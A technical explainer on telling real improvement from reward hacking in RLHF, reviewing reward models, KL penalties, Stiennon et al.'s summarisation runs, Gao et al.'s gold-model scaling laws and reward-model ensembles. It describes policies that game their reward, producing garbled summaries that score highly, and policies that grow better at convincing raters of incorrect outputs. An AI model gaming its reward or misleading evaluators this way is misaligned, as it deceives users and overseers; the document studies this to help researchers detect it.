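# Telling real improvement from reward hacking in RLHF by controlled experiment

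## Why a rising reward does not show that a model has improved

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers collect human judgments on pairs of answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, and developers have used some form of it for most large chatbots since then.

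The reward nearly always rises during training because the algorithm is designed to raise it. The language model's answers may have improved, or the model may have learned to produce answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking. A chart of the reward looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

### How RLHF works

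Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard RLHF recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces the SFT model.

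The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, with one preferred and one rejected answer in each. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. As Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usual way to turn such numbers into predictions is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂),

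P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. If one answer's reward is one point higher, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is about 73%, and with a two-point gap it is about 88%. Training fits the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimising −log σ(reward of the preferred answer − reward of the rejected one).

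Only the difference between two rewards is meaningful, because adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the reward model's predictions. A reward of 4 therefore means nothing by itself. If the reward rises from 1 to 3, the reward model predicts that people would choose the new answer over the old one about 88% of the time, but no person has made that comparison.

In the last stage the SFT model becomes the policy, the usual word in reinforcement learning for the model in training. The policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small, limited steps. Their 31,000 prompts for this stage carried no human labels at all. The basic objective is to maximise

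E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over answers that the policy π writes, of log π(y|x) − log π_SFT(y|x), the difference between the log-probabilities the two models give each answer. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the policy often writes things that the SFT model would almost never write. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty per unit of KL divergence.

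*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which applied the same method to summaries of Reddit posts, gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy. The penalty does not correct the reward model's mistakes. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), adding it raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence but produced no measurable gain on the separate reward model used as ground truth.

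The basic difficulty of RLHF also arises with other ways of optimising a score and with other scores. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. An LLM judge is a language model that grades answers in place of people, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a judge passes its biases on to the policy, and that a program which checks only the final answer cannot distinguish a lucky guess from sound reasoning.

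### The reward, the raters and the quality of the answers

RLHF involves three quantities that are easily confused under the name "quality". The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. Human approval is what raters say when they compare answers, usually quickly and for pay. True quality is how well the answers do what the developers want, and the developers have to measure it independently of the proxy reward.

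The proxy reward diverges from the raters' approval because the reward model predicts the raters' preferences imperfectly. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to make small edits that improved summaries. When the edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of two reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Raters' approval can also differ from true quality. Stiennon and colleagues report that an earlier OpenAI project on summaries ended with a model whose output the raters thought good and the researchers thought fairly poor. For their own project, they trained the raters in detail, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Raters then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons. The researchers, who set the standard, agreed with one another on only 73%, so they disagreed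 on about a quarter of the pairs. Summaries are also easy to judge, because the rater can read the original post. A rater who has two minutes to assess a long answer about tax law can judge its tone and layout, but probably not whether the rule it cites exists.

A policy can raise its reward by exploiting the raters' mistakes as well as the reward model's, and the raters' mistakes are harder to detect. If only the reward model makes the mistake, a human evaluation will reveal it, because people dislike the resulting answers. If the raters make it themselves, the reward model may have learned their habits accurately, and a new round of human ratings will confirm the error. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

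When the proxy reward rises, true quality may have risen with it. Quality may also have stalled, with the extra reward coming from features that do nothing for the user. It may have risen and then fallen, a pattern that Stiennon and colleagues observed with human judges and that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses as the starting point for its mathematics. Or it may have risen for a reason unrelated to the reward. A model that can already solve a kind of problem may solve it more reliably after almost any further training, and in that case the reward did not cause the gain, however closely quality tracks reward.

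### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Reward hacking is when a policy raises the proxy reward by exploiting errors in that reward, so that true quality stalls or falls. Overoptimization is the stretch of training past the point where more proxy reward stops bringing more true quality. The terms overlap considerably in practice, and both describe instances of Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

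Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. An overoptimized policy scores well on new examples too, but the measure is faulty. Testing on held-out examples, the usual safeguard in machine learning, therefore does not detect overoptimization if the same reward model scores them.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two possible policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although the owner would rather have the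 two clean rooms. That proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is not hackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. Once the set of policies includes every possible random mixture of actions, almost every proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that the only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant.

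The theorem is a valuable warning to designers, but it gives an experimenter little to measure. No reward model fitted to a finite set of human choices will rank every possible policy correctly, so any RLHF run counts as "hackable" before it begins. The definition also covers all policies that could exist, whether or not training will reach them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking" and that finding out when hacking occurs takes empirical work. Finally, the definition takes the true reward as given, while experimenters have to construct a measurement of it.

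Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give a more measurable definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, for which the SFT model is the natural choice in RLHF. A score counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, which excludes, for example, the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking has occurred when the policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their RLHF test, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37 on the large model. Training on the proxy without any penalty lowered this to 9.16, and training with the best-chosen KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

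This gives the experimenter a baseline for comparison, but the threshold is lenient. A policy would pass if it improved greatly and then lost most of the gain, or if its quality never changed while its reward rose sharply. The test also used a large reward model as its measure of true quality, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack that model too, given enough optimisation.

### What a controlled experiment adds

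Consider an invented case. A company trains an assistant with RLHF, and over the run the average reward rises by two points. The average answer also grows from 150 words to 300. By the Bradley-Terry formula people should now prefer the new answers about 88% of the time, and the team is pleased. Several explanations fit what it has seen:

- The answers are better, and they are longer because a good answer to these questions needs the room.
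- The reward model overrates length, and the added 150 words are padding that raters would dislike if anyone asked them.
- Raters themselves take length for thoroughness when they are in a hurry. The reward model copied them faithfully, and the longer answers contain more mistakes.
- The answers are better, but further training on these prompts would have improved them under nearly any reward.
- The early part of the run brought real improvement and the later part brought padding.

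Neither more training nor a more precise estimate of the average reward will distinguish real improvement from reward hacking, because of confounds. A confound is a factor that changes together with the one under study and could produce the result by itself. Length is the obvious confound here, as it was when Stiennon and colleagues judged summaries, and the additional training is another.

To deal with confounds, a team can run a control arm, which is a training run that uses the same SFT model, prompts, number of steps and value of β as the main run but changes one factor. The team chooses that factor based on the explanation it wants to rule out. If it suspects that length explains the apparent improvement, it can train a second assistant on a reward that depends only on length and see how much of the improvement reappears. If it suspects that any training would have produced the same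 result, it can replace the reward with a coin toss. The most common comparison, between the finished assistant and the SFT model, cannot test either explanation because the reward, the amount of training and the length of the answers have all changed at once.

The experiment also needs a measure of quality that is not used in training. For the invented assistant, this might be a panel of specialists who have an hour per answer, access to reference works, and no knowledge of which model wrote what. It matters a great deal how independent the measure is of the training signal. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who were absent from the training data, and they also asked contractors who had produced none of that data to judge the answers. The new contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. This is good evidence that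 the model had not merely learned to please particular individuals, but much weaker evidence that the preference did not rest on a mistake most contractors would make under the same conditions. A measure can also become less independent with use. A team that compares twenty versions of its assistant on the specialists' marks and releases the one with the highest marks has begun to optimise those marks too.

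The experiment needs both the control arm and the specialists' marks. If the team compares its two assistants by the proxy reward, the one trained on that reward will almost certainly score higher, so the control arm will be of no use. If the team has the specialists' marks but no control arm, it may learn that the assistant now makes fewer mistakes, but not whether the reward model contributed to the improvement.

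## Summaries judged by people as optimisation increased

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and paid people to judge the results. The summaries came from ordinary training runs and from a series of runs that optimised the reward increasingly hard. People preferred the summaries from the ordinary runs to the ones Reddit users had written. The most extreme run produced rude, garbled summaries that the reward model rated highly. The models were very small by current standards, but the experiment plotted human judgments and the reward model's scores on the same graph, showing where they diverged.

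### The copying problem of 2019

The project followed *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. While the policy was training, raters from the data-labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries, up to 60,000 times for each kind of text, and the researchers kept retraining the reward model on the new choices.

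Raters preferred the trained model's summary to the reference summary on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The Reddit references were the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summaries that many people add to the end of their own posts, and the news references were the published summaries. Ziegler and colleagues found these results worrisome because the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. The only visible skill it showed was skipping openings such as "hi" or "hello", which the untrained model also did.

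The "lead-3" baseline copies the first three sentences of a text and involves no learning. Raters preferred it to the reference summaries on 97% of Reddit posts and to the trained model's summaries on 55%. Since a rule that ignores a post's content can win that often, a 96% win rate is no evidence that a model has learned to summarise.

Copying did make summaries more accurate, since a copied sentence is usually true to its source. Raters had instructions to penalise information that was not in the source, but none about copying. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model themselves. The post supported every statement in 26 of the copying model's summaries, compared with 8 from a model that had only imitated reference summaries. But they did not think accuracy adequately explained why raters liked copied text so much better than summaries written by people. They concluded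 that some raters were probably checking mainly for copying, because that is quick, and that their quality control had failed to catch it. Live data collection made this worse, because the reward model might already have trained on a careless rater's choices by the time anyone identified that rater.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a blog post on the 2020 project, describes a much closer relationship with the raters. The company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. Researchers spoke to them individually on video calls and explained what they meant by a good summary. The team also stopped collecting data live. Instead, it gathered comparisons in batches and trained each policy against a fixed reward model, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended.

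Both projects checked these results by measuring how often raters and researchers made the same choice. The raw percentages are not comparable, because the 2019 raters chose among four summaries and the 2020 raters between two. A simple correction is (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Project | Agreement by chance | Researcher and rater | Two researchers |
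|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit posts | 25% | 38% (corrected: 0.17) | 61% (corrected: 0.48) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 50% | 77% (corrected: 0.54) | 73% (corrected: 0.46) |

The researchers agreed with one another about as often in both projects, so the task had probably not become much easier. The raters had improved from slightly better than chance to about the researchers' level. The comparison is rough, because the summaries differed and the 2019 figures rest on only 100 queries. The 2019 paper also contradicts itself, since its main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters, but its appendix table gives that figure for pairs of raters.

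High agreement shows that the raters applied the researchers' standard, which the 2019 raters had failed to do. It does not show how much the better labelling contributed to the better summaries, because the 2020 team also used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and started the reinforcement learning from an SFT model. The team did not run a comparison in which only the labelling changed.

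### The gain and the checks on it

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people preferred each model's summary to the reference summary. The rate was 61% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, but 43% for a model about ten times as large trained only to imitate reference summaries. The rate for the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback was about 70%.

A model that imitated the reference summaries perfectly would beat them only about half the time. The feedback-trained models exceeded 50% because they had information about which summaries people like, which is missing from the references. This also makes the comparison with the supervised model uneven, because collecting the feedback took thousands of hours of raters' time and the supervised model had no equivalent. A fairer baseline would be a model trained to imitate excellent summaries, with the same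 money spent on having people write them. Stiennon and colleagues wanted this baseline but could not afford it. Their result therefore shows that human feedback improved the summaries, but not that reinforcement learning was the best use of the raters' time.

Length was the most obvious alternative explanation. The raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies drifted to the longest length the task allowed. In an appendix, Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much this mattered with a logistic regression, which predicts the raters' choice from two facts: which models wrote the two summaries, and the ratio of their lengths. In symbols,

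log-odds that people prefer A to B = a_A − a_B + c · log(length of A / length of B),

where a_A and a_B stand for the appeal of each model's summaries at equal length, and c for the effect of length. If the two lengths are equal, the last term is zero, and the remaining terms give a length-adjusted preference. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model the adjustment lowered the win rate from about 70% to about 65%. Length thus accounted for about 5 of the 20 percentage points by which the model beat an even split.

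This is good evidence that most of the gain did not come from raters preferring longer summaries, but the adjustment is a statistical estimate. It assumes that extra length has the same effect whoever wrote the summary. It may overcorrect, since a longer summary can also include more of what matters, or undercorrect, if padding came with other features that raters liked. The task also capped summaries at 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the policies could not exploit length much further. Later researchers tested the effect more directly by training a policy on length alone.

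Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage of the post's important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback-trained models beat the supervised ones on all four, most clearly on coverage. The larger feedback-trained model received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 20% for a supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. The policy is therefore unlikely to have traded accuracy for a pleasing style, at least as far as the raters could tell. However, coverage, which improved most, is also the quality that benefits most from extra words.

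The last check was on news articles, which none of the human feedback had covered. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it wrote much shorter ones. OpenAI reports that, at equal length, raters scored the model's summaries above the published ones. The published summaries are easy to beat, since the 2019 raters had preferred an article's first three sentences to them 89% of the time. Nearly matching the model trained on news is stronger evidence, and makes it unlikely that the model had just learned a trick that works only on Reddit posts. It could still have learned a trick that works on the raters, because the same team judged the news summaries.

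### Pushing the reward further

To find out how far they could trust the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with KL penalties of different strengths. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries, and the researchers plotted the raters' preferences alongside those the reward model predicted.

People's actual preference for the summaries rose with light optimisation, peaked while the policy was still fairly close to the SFT model, then fell further and further below the reward model's prediction. Eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human preferences, so choosing policies by predicted score would have favoured the ones people liked less.

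OpenAI reports that the summaries people liked best had roughly the same predicted reward as reference summaries at the 99th percentile. Beyond that point, the policy earned scores that almost no human-written summary had earned, and the reward model had seen few examples to base them on. A team could watch for this threshold in its own runs without hiring anyone, but the finding comes from one reward model and one task, so the threshold may differ elsewhere.

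The most heavily optimised policy reached a KL divergence of 250 from the SFT model, which means the SFT model would essentially never have written its summaries. If a summary has about 50 tokens, the divergence is about 5 per token, so a typical token was roughly 150 times as probable under the trained policy as under the SFT model (e⁵ ≈ 148).

In one Reddit post, an athletic 28-year-old wonders whether it is too late to start gymnastics. A normal summary says that a "28yo guy would like to get into gymnastics for the first time". The over-optimised one calls the poster a "dude" who "stubbornly postponees" the hobby, makes rambling, misspelled remarks about fitness, and ends "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls", though the post mentions no policy. In the paper's appendix, summaries of quite different posts end with nearly the same plea, one about a landlord and another about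 a workplace, often including "pls halp". One plausible explanation is that many Reddit posts ask for advice, so a good summary often states what the poster wants, and the model learned an exaggerated form of that request which scored well on any post.

The final reward models did well on ordinary tests. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the two models scored the improved version higher 79.4% and 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred it. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, the models scored the correct version higher at least 92.9% of the time. The graph comes from an earlier reward model, so these figures do not exactly describe the model that failed. Still, high accuracy on ordinary summaries does not show that a reward model is safe to optimise against, because such tests use text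 that people or lightly trained models wrote, while a heavily optimised policy searches for text unlike any of it.

Because the graph used an earlier reward model, it also does not show how close the final policies were to their own peak. People preferred those policies' summaries to the references, so the policies had not gone disastrously past the peak, but a somewhat weaker or stronger penalty might have produced better summaries.

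The runs also varied only the penalty, but a team can limit optimisation by ending a run early instead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* later found that the two methods had nearly the same effect, though it used a reward model as ground truth and the result might be sensitive to training settings. If the same is true with human judges, the graph also shows what happens when a single run goes on too long. Human ratings are too expensive to collect at many points along a run, so later researchers replaced the judges with a large reward model and fitted curves to the rise and fall in its scores.

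### A comparison with ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues also optimised ROUGE, a standard automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. For this comparison they used best-of-n sampling, with either ROUGE or a reward model as the score. This is the closest thing in the paper to a control arm, because only the score changed. Best-of-n involves no further training, so extra training cannot explain any difference.

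Human-judged quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. Selection alone was therefore not enough to produce the gain, and the reward models contained useful information about what people wanted. The ROUGE result shows that overoptimisation can occur with a fixed formula as well as with learned rewards.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with raters on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from the feedback-trained models, which is no better than chance. The reward models still agreed with raters on about 62% of the pairs from the feedback-trained models. A team that validates an automatic score on its starting model's answers can therefore overestimate how well the score will work on the trained model's answers.

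### Errors that the raters do not notice

Like human evaluation in general, the graph of predicted and actual preference cannot reveal mistakes that the raters share. If the policy had learned to add plausible details that were not in the posts, and the raters had missed them, both curves would have kept rising together.

The 2019 project came close to this, and Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people whose choices had trained it. They noticed the problem by measuring how much the model copied, trying the lead-3 rule, and checking summaries against the posts. The closer supervision of 2020 made raters less likely to take such shortcuts, but it could not correct a mistake that the researchers also made, because raters were judged by their agreement with the researchers.

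Summaries of short posts are easy to check, and raters found some inaccurate ones from the best model. In later experiments on harder tasks, where raters had little time, policies became better at convincing them that the outputs were correct, but the outputs were not correct more often.

The 2020 experiment can at least be repeated. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) rebuilt the summarisation pipeline with public code and released the trained models and their training records. A team could use these to add things the original lacked, such as a control arm that changes only the labelling, or a slow check of every claim in a summary against the post.

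## A large reward model in place of human judges

Repeating Stiennon and colleagues' graph for reward models of many sizes, or for many amounts of training data, would have required far too many human ratings. So in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, also at OpenAI, replaced the human raters with a large reward model and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. This score rose and then fell, as people's ratings had, and they fitted formulas to the curves.

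### How the design works

The large model, which they called the gold reward model, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. The experiment had four steps.

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model scored both answers in each pair. The researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave them 100,000 labelled pairs, of which they kept 10% for testing.
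2. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Each of them served as a proxy reward.
3. They optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO.
4. At many points along the way they also scored the policy's answers with the gold model. The optimisation never used these scores.

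The proxies learn from the gold model just as an ordinary reward model learns from raters, but the gold model can judge millions of answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) later used the same design in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They generated and scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million answers in total, which is more than any team could pay people to judge. This took about 700 hours of computing on A100 chips.

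Cheap labels also let researchers change one factor at a time. They can train a small and a large proxy on the same pairs, or the same proxy on 2,000 pairs and on 90,000, and then optimise the same policy against each, so that every run has a matching control.

Only differences between rewards are meaningful, so Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores to make the starting policy's average score zero. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, which makes the curves comparable across proxies.

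### The fitted curves

The formulas use the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n there is no need to measure the divergence, because researchers calculate it as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that this standard formula is strictly an upper bound. The gold reward R then follows

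- R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n,
- R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The researchers fitted a and b separately for each method and each proxy. A larger a means a bigger gain per unit of distance, and a larger b means the gain erodes sooner.

For best-of-n, the curve ad − bd² peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at distance d = a/(2b), where the height is a²/(4b). One caption in the paper wrongly gives a/(2b) as the maximum score. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its height is b·e^(a/b − 1).

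Here is an invented example for best-of-n, with a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples, and the curve is nearly flat around its peak. Going from 148 samples to 1,000 lowers the gold score by only 0.05 of a standard deviation. A gold model makes finding the peak affordable, because a team relying on human scores would need roughly 6,000 independent ratings of each set of answers to have a good chance of detecting a decline this small.

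Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it must be wrong for very small distances, but they kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's score.

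Measuring distance by the square root has a theoretical basis. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy within a KL divergence of K can gain more than σ√(2K) on average. In the invented example, the limit at the peak is √8, or about 2.8, so optimizing the imperfect proxy achieves little more than a third of the maximum gain at that distance.

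KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning used far more of it both to reach the peak gold score and to pass it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, the same coefficient *a* worked for proxies of every size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. By the formulas above, a smaller *b* makes the peak higher and moves it farther from the initial policy.

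Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that the gains from enlarging the reward model continue even when it is larger than the policy. They trained policies to write stories and used language models as judges to pick the better of two stories. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes on stories, labelled the training data for judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Among judges that gave their verdict directly, the largest produced the best 4-billion-parameter policy.

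Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same error on test data would withstand optimisation equally well, and found weak evidence for this. Newer results from Raychev and colleagues count against using test accuracy as a guide. They compared the direct judges with judges that wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, yet policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched comparisons. Similarly, one reasoning judge produced a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did later in its training, at 82.3%. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the experiment does not show that reasoning itself made the policies worse.

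Reward models also need a minimum amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxies of every size did barely better than chance, and optimising against them brought little gain. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, whereas 8,000 different comparisons did.

Above that level more data helped, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues proposed one after training proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold gain grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and √(log M) rises by only about 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation against 99.2%, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Their theory also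 implies that the KL divergence a team can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of M. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy.

The evidence on how policy size affects reward hacking is mixed. Gao and colleagues tried two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Raychev and colleagues tried four sizes. With a reasoning judge of fixed size, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion one at around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best when the run ended after about 460 steps. With a direct judge, larger policies reached higher gold scores. Raychev and colleagues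 measured training steps rather than KL divergence, so their results do not contradict those of Gao and colleagues, but they make it risky to reuse a smaller policy's stopping point for a larger one.

Like early stopping, the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' runs affected the gold score only through how far the policy moved. Later results on the penalty seem to conflict, but this account can explain them:

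- Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, raised the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 and obtained better answers after the same amount of training. Their policy had been going past its peak, and the penalty held it back.
- Raychev and colleagues got their best gold scores with the weakest setting of a similar restraint. Their policies had probably not yet reached a peak, so holding them back only cost them improvement.

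A penalty that worked in one project is therefore no guide to the next, unless the team knows where the new peak lies.

Developers often retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers and then optimise again. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but they extended their formula to cover it. Suppose that the policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model each time and unchanged values of a and b. Then

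R = k · (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k),

which is b·d·log k more than a single run would give.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, and most of the improvement came in the first three. In the first round the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth it stayed positive, though a little overoptimization remained. The best method trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the SFT model every round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. The results support retraining the reward model, but the experiment did not test the formula, which assumes that the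 distances add up from round to round.

### Why random noise cannot make the gold score fall

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, and Gao and colleagues asked which of them could produce the decline. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, the proxy score equals the gold score plus random noise. Choosing the answers with the highest proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happened to be positive.

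Write X for the gold score, Z for the noise and X̂ = X + Z for the proxy. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score x̂ is

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Suppose both averages are zero. If the noise and the gold score have equal variance, the fraction is one half, and an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1. If the noise has three times the variance of the gold score, the expected gold score is only 0.5. Noise of this kind makes the expected gain in gold score smaller than the gain in proxy score, but the fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average.

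Because the measured gold scores did fall, either the noise broke these assumptions or something else caused the fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, cite an earlier demonstration that heavy-tailed errors can cause reward hacking. When errors are heavy-tailed, very large ones are much more common than under a normal distribution, so the highest-scoring answers owe their scores mostly to error.

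Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. As optimisation continues, the policy produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and features that accompanied quality in that data no longer do. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, but a reward model that learned this will also favour answers that are far too long. The researchers suggested that regressional Goodhart lowers a and extremal Goodhart produces b. This fits their observation that b shrinks as reward models get larger, but they did not measure the two effects separately. They also warned that the curves might not hold for policies that, unlike theirs, could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

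### Label noise and ensembles

Gao and colleagues' labels were unrealistically clean. They always marked the response with the higher gold-model score as better, however small the difference, whereas human raters often disagree. Coste and colleagues repeated the design with openly available models and reversed 25% of the labels at random.

They wanted to know whether an ensemble of several reward models would be harder to exploit than a single one. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest of the five, and taking the average minus λ times the variance among the five scores. Subtracting the variance penalises answers the models disagree about.

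In best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. Taking the plain average still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken model can pull the average up. With the other two methods, the gold score did not decline within the range tested. Preventing a decline under PPO also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and the policy then performed noticeably worse.

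These results were encouraging, but taking the lowest score helps only if at least one model gives a bad answer a low score. Five models trained from the same pretrained model on the same data are likely to share many mistakes. Wolf and colleagues instead combined reward models from successive rounds, but averaging them worked no better than using the newest one. Ensembles did considerably better when the individual reward models were larger.

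Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels. They made the gold model's choice less certain when two answers had similar scores, which changed 33.6% of the labels, and the gains still fit √(log M) well. But the errors in both experiments were random, so they tend to cancel out as the data grow. Real raters also make systematic errors, such as the preference for copied sentences that Ziegler and colleagues encountered, and a reward model learns those errors more thoroughly with more data.

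### The gold model's own mistakes

A gold model also has faults, so the experiment's measure of true quality can rate a wrong answer above a correct one. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, it chose "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. With n = 30,000, it chose a sentence about potholes letting in water and damaging vehicles, which is wrong but has a gold score of 0.55.

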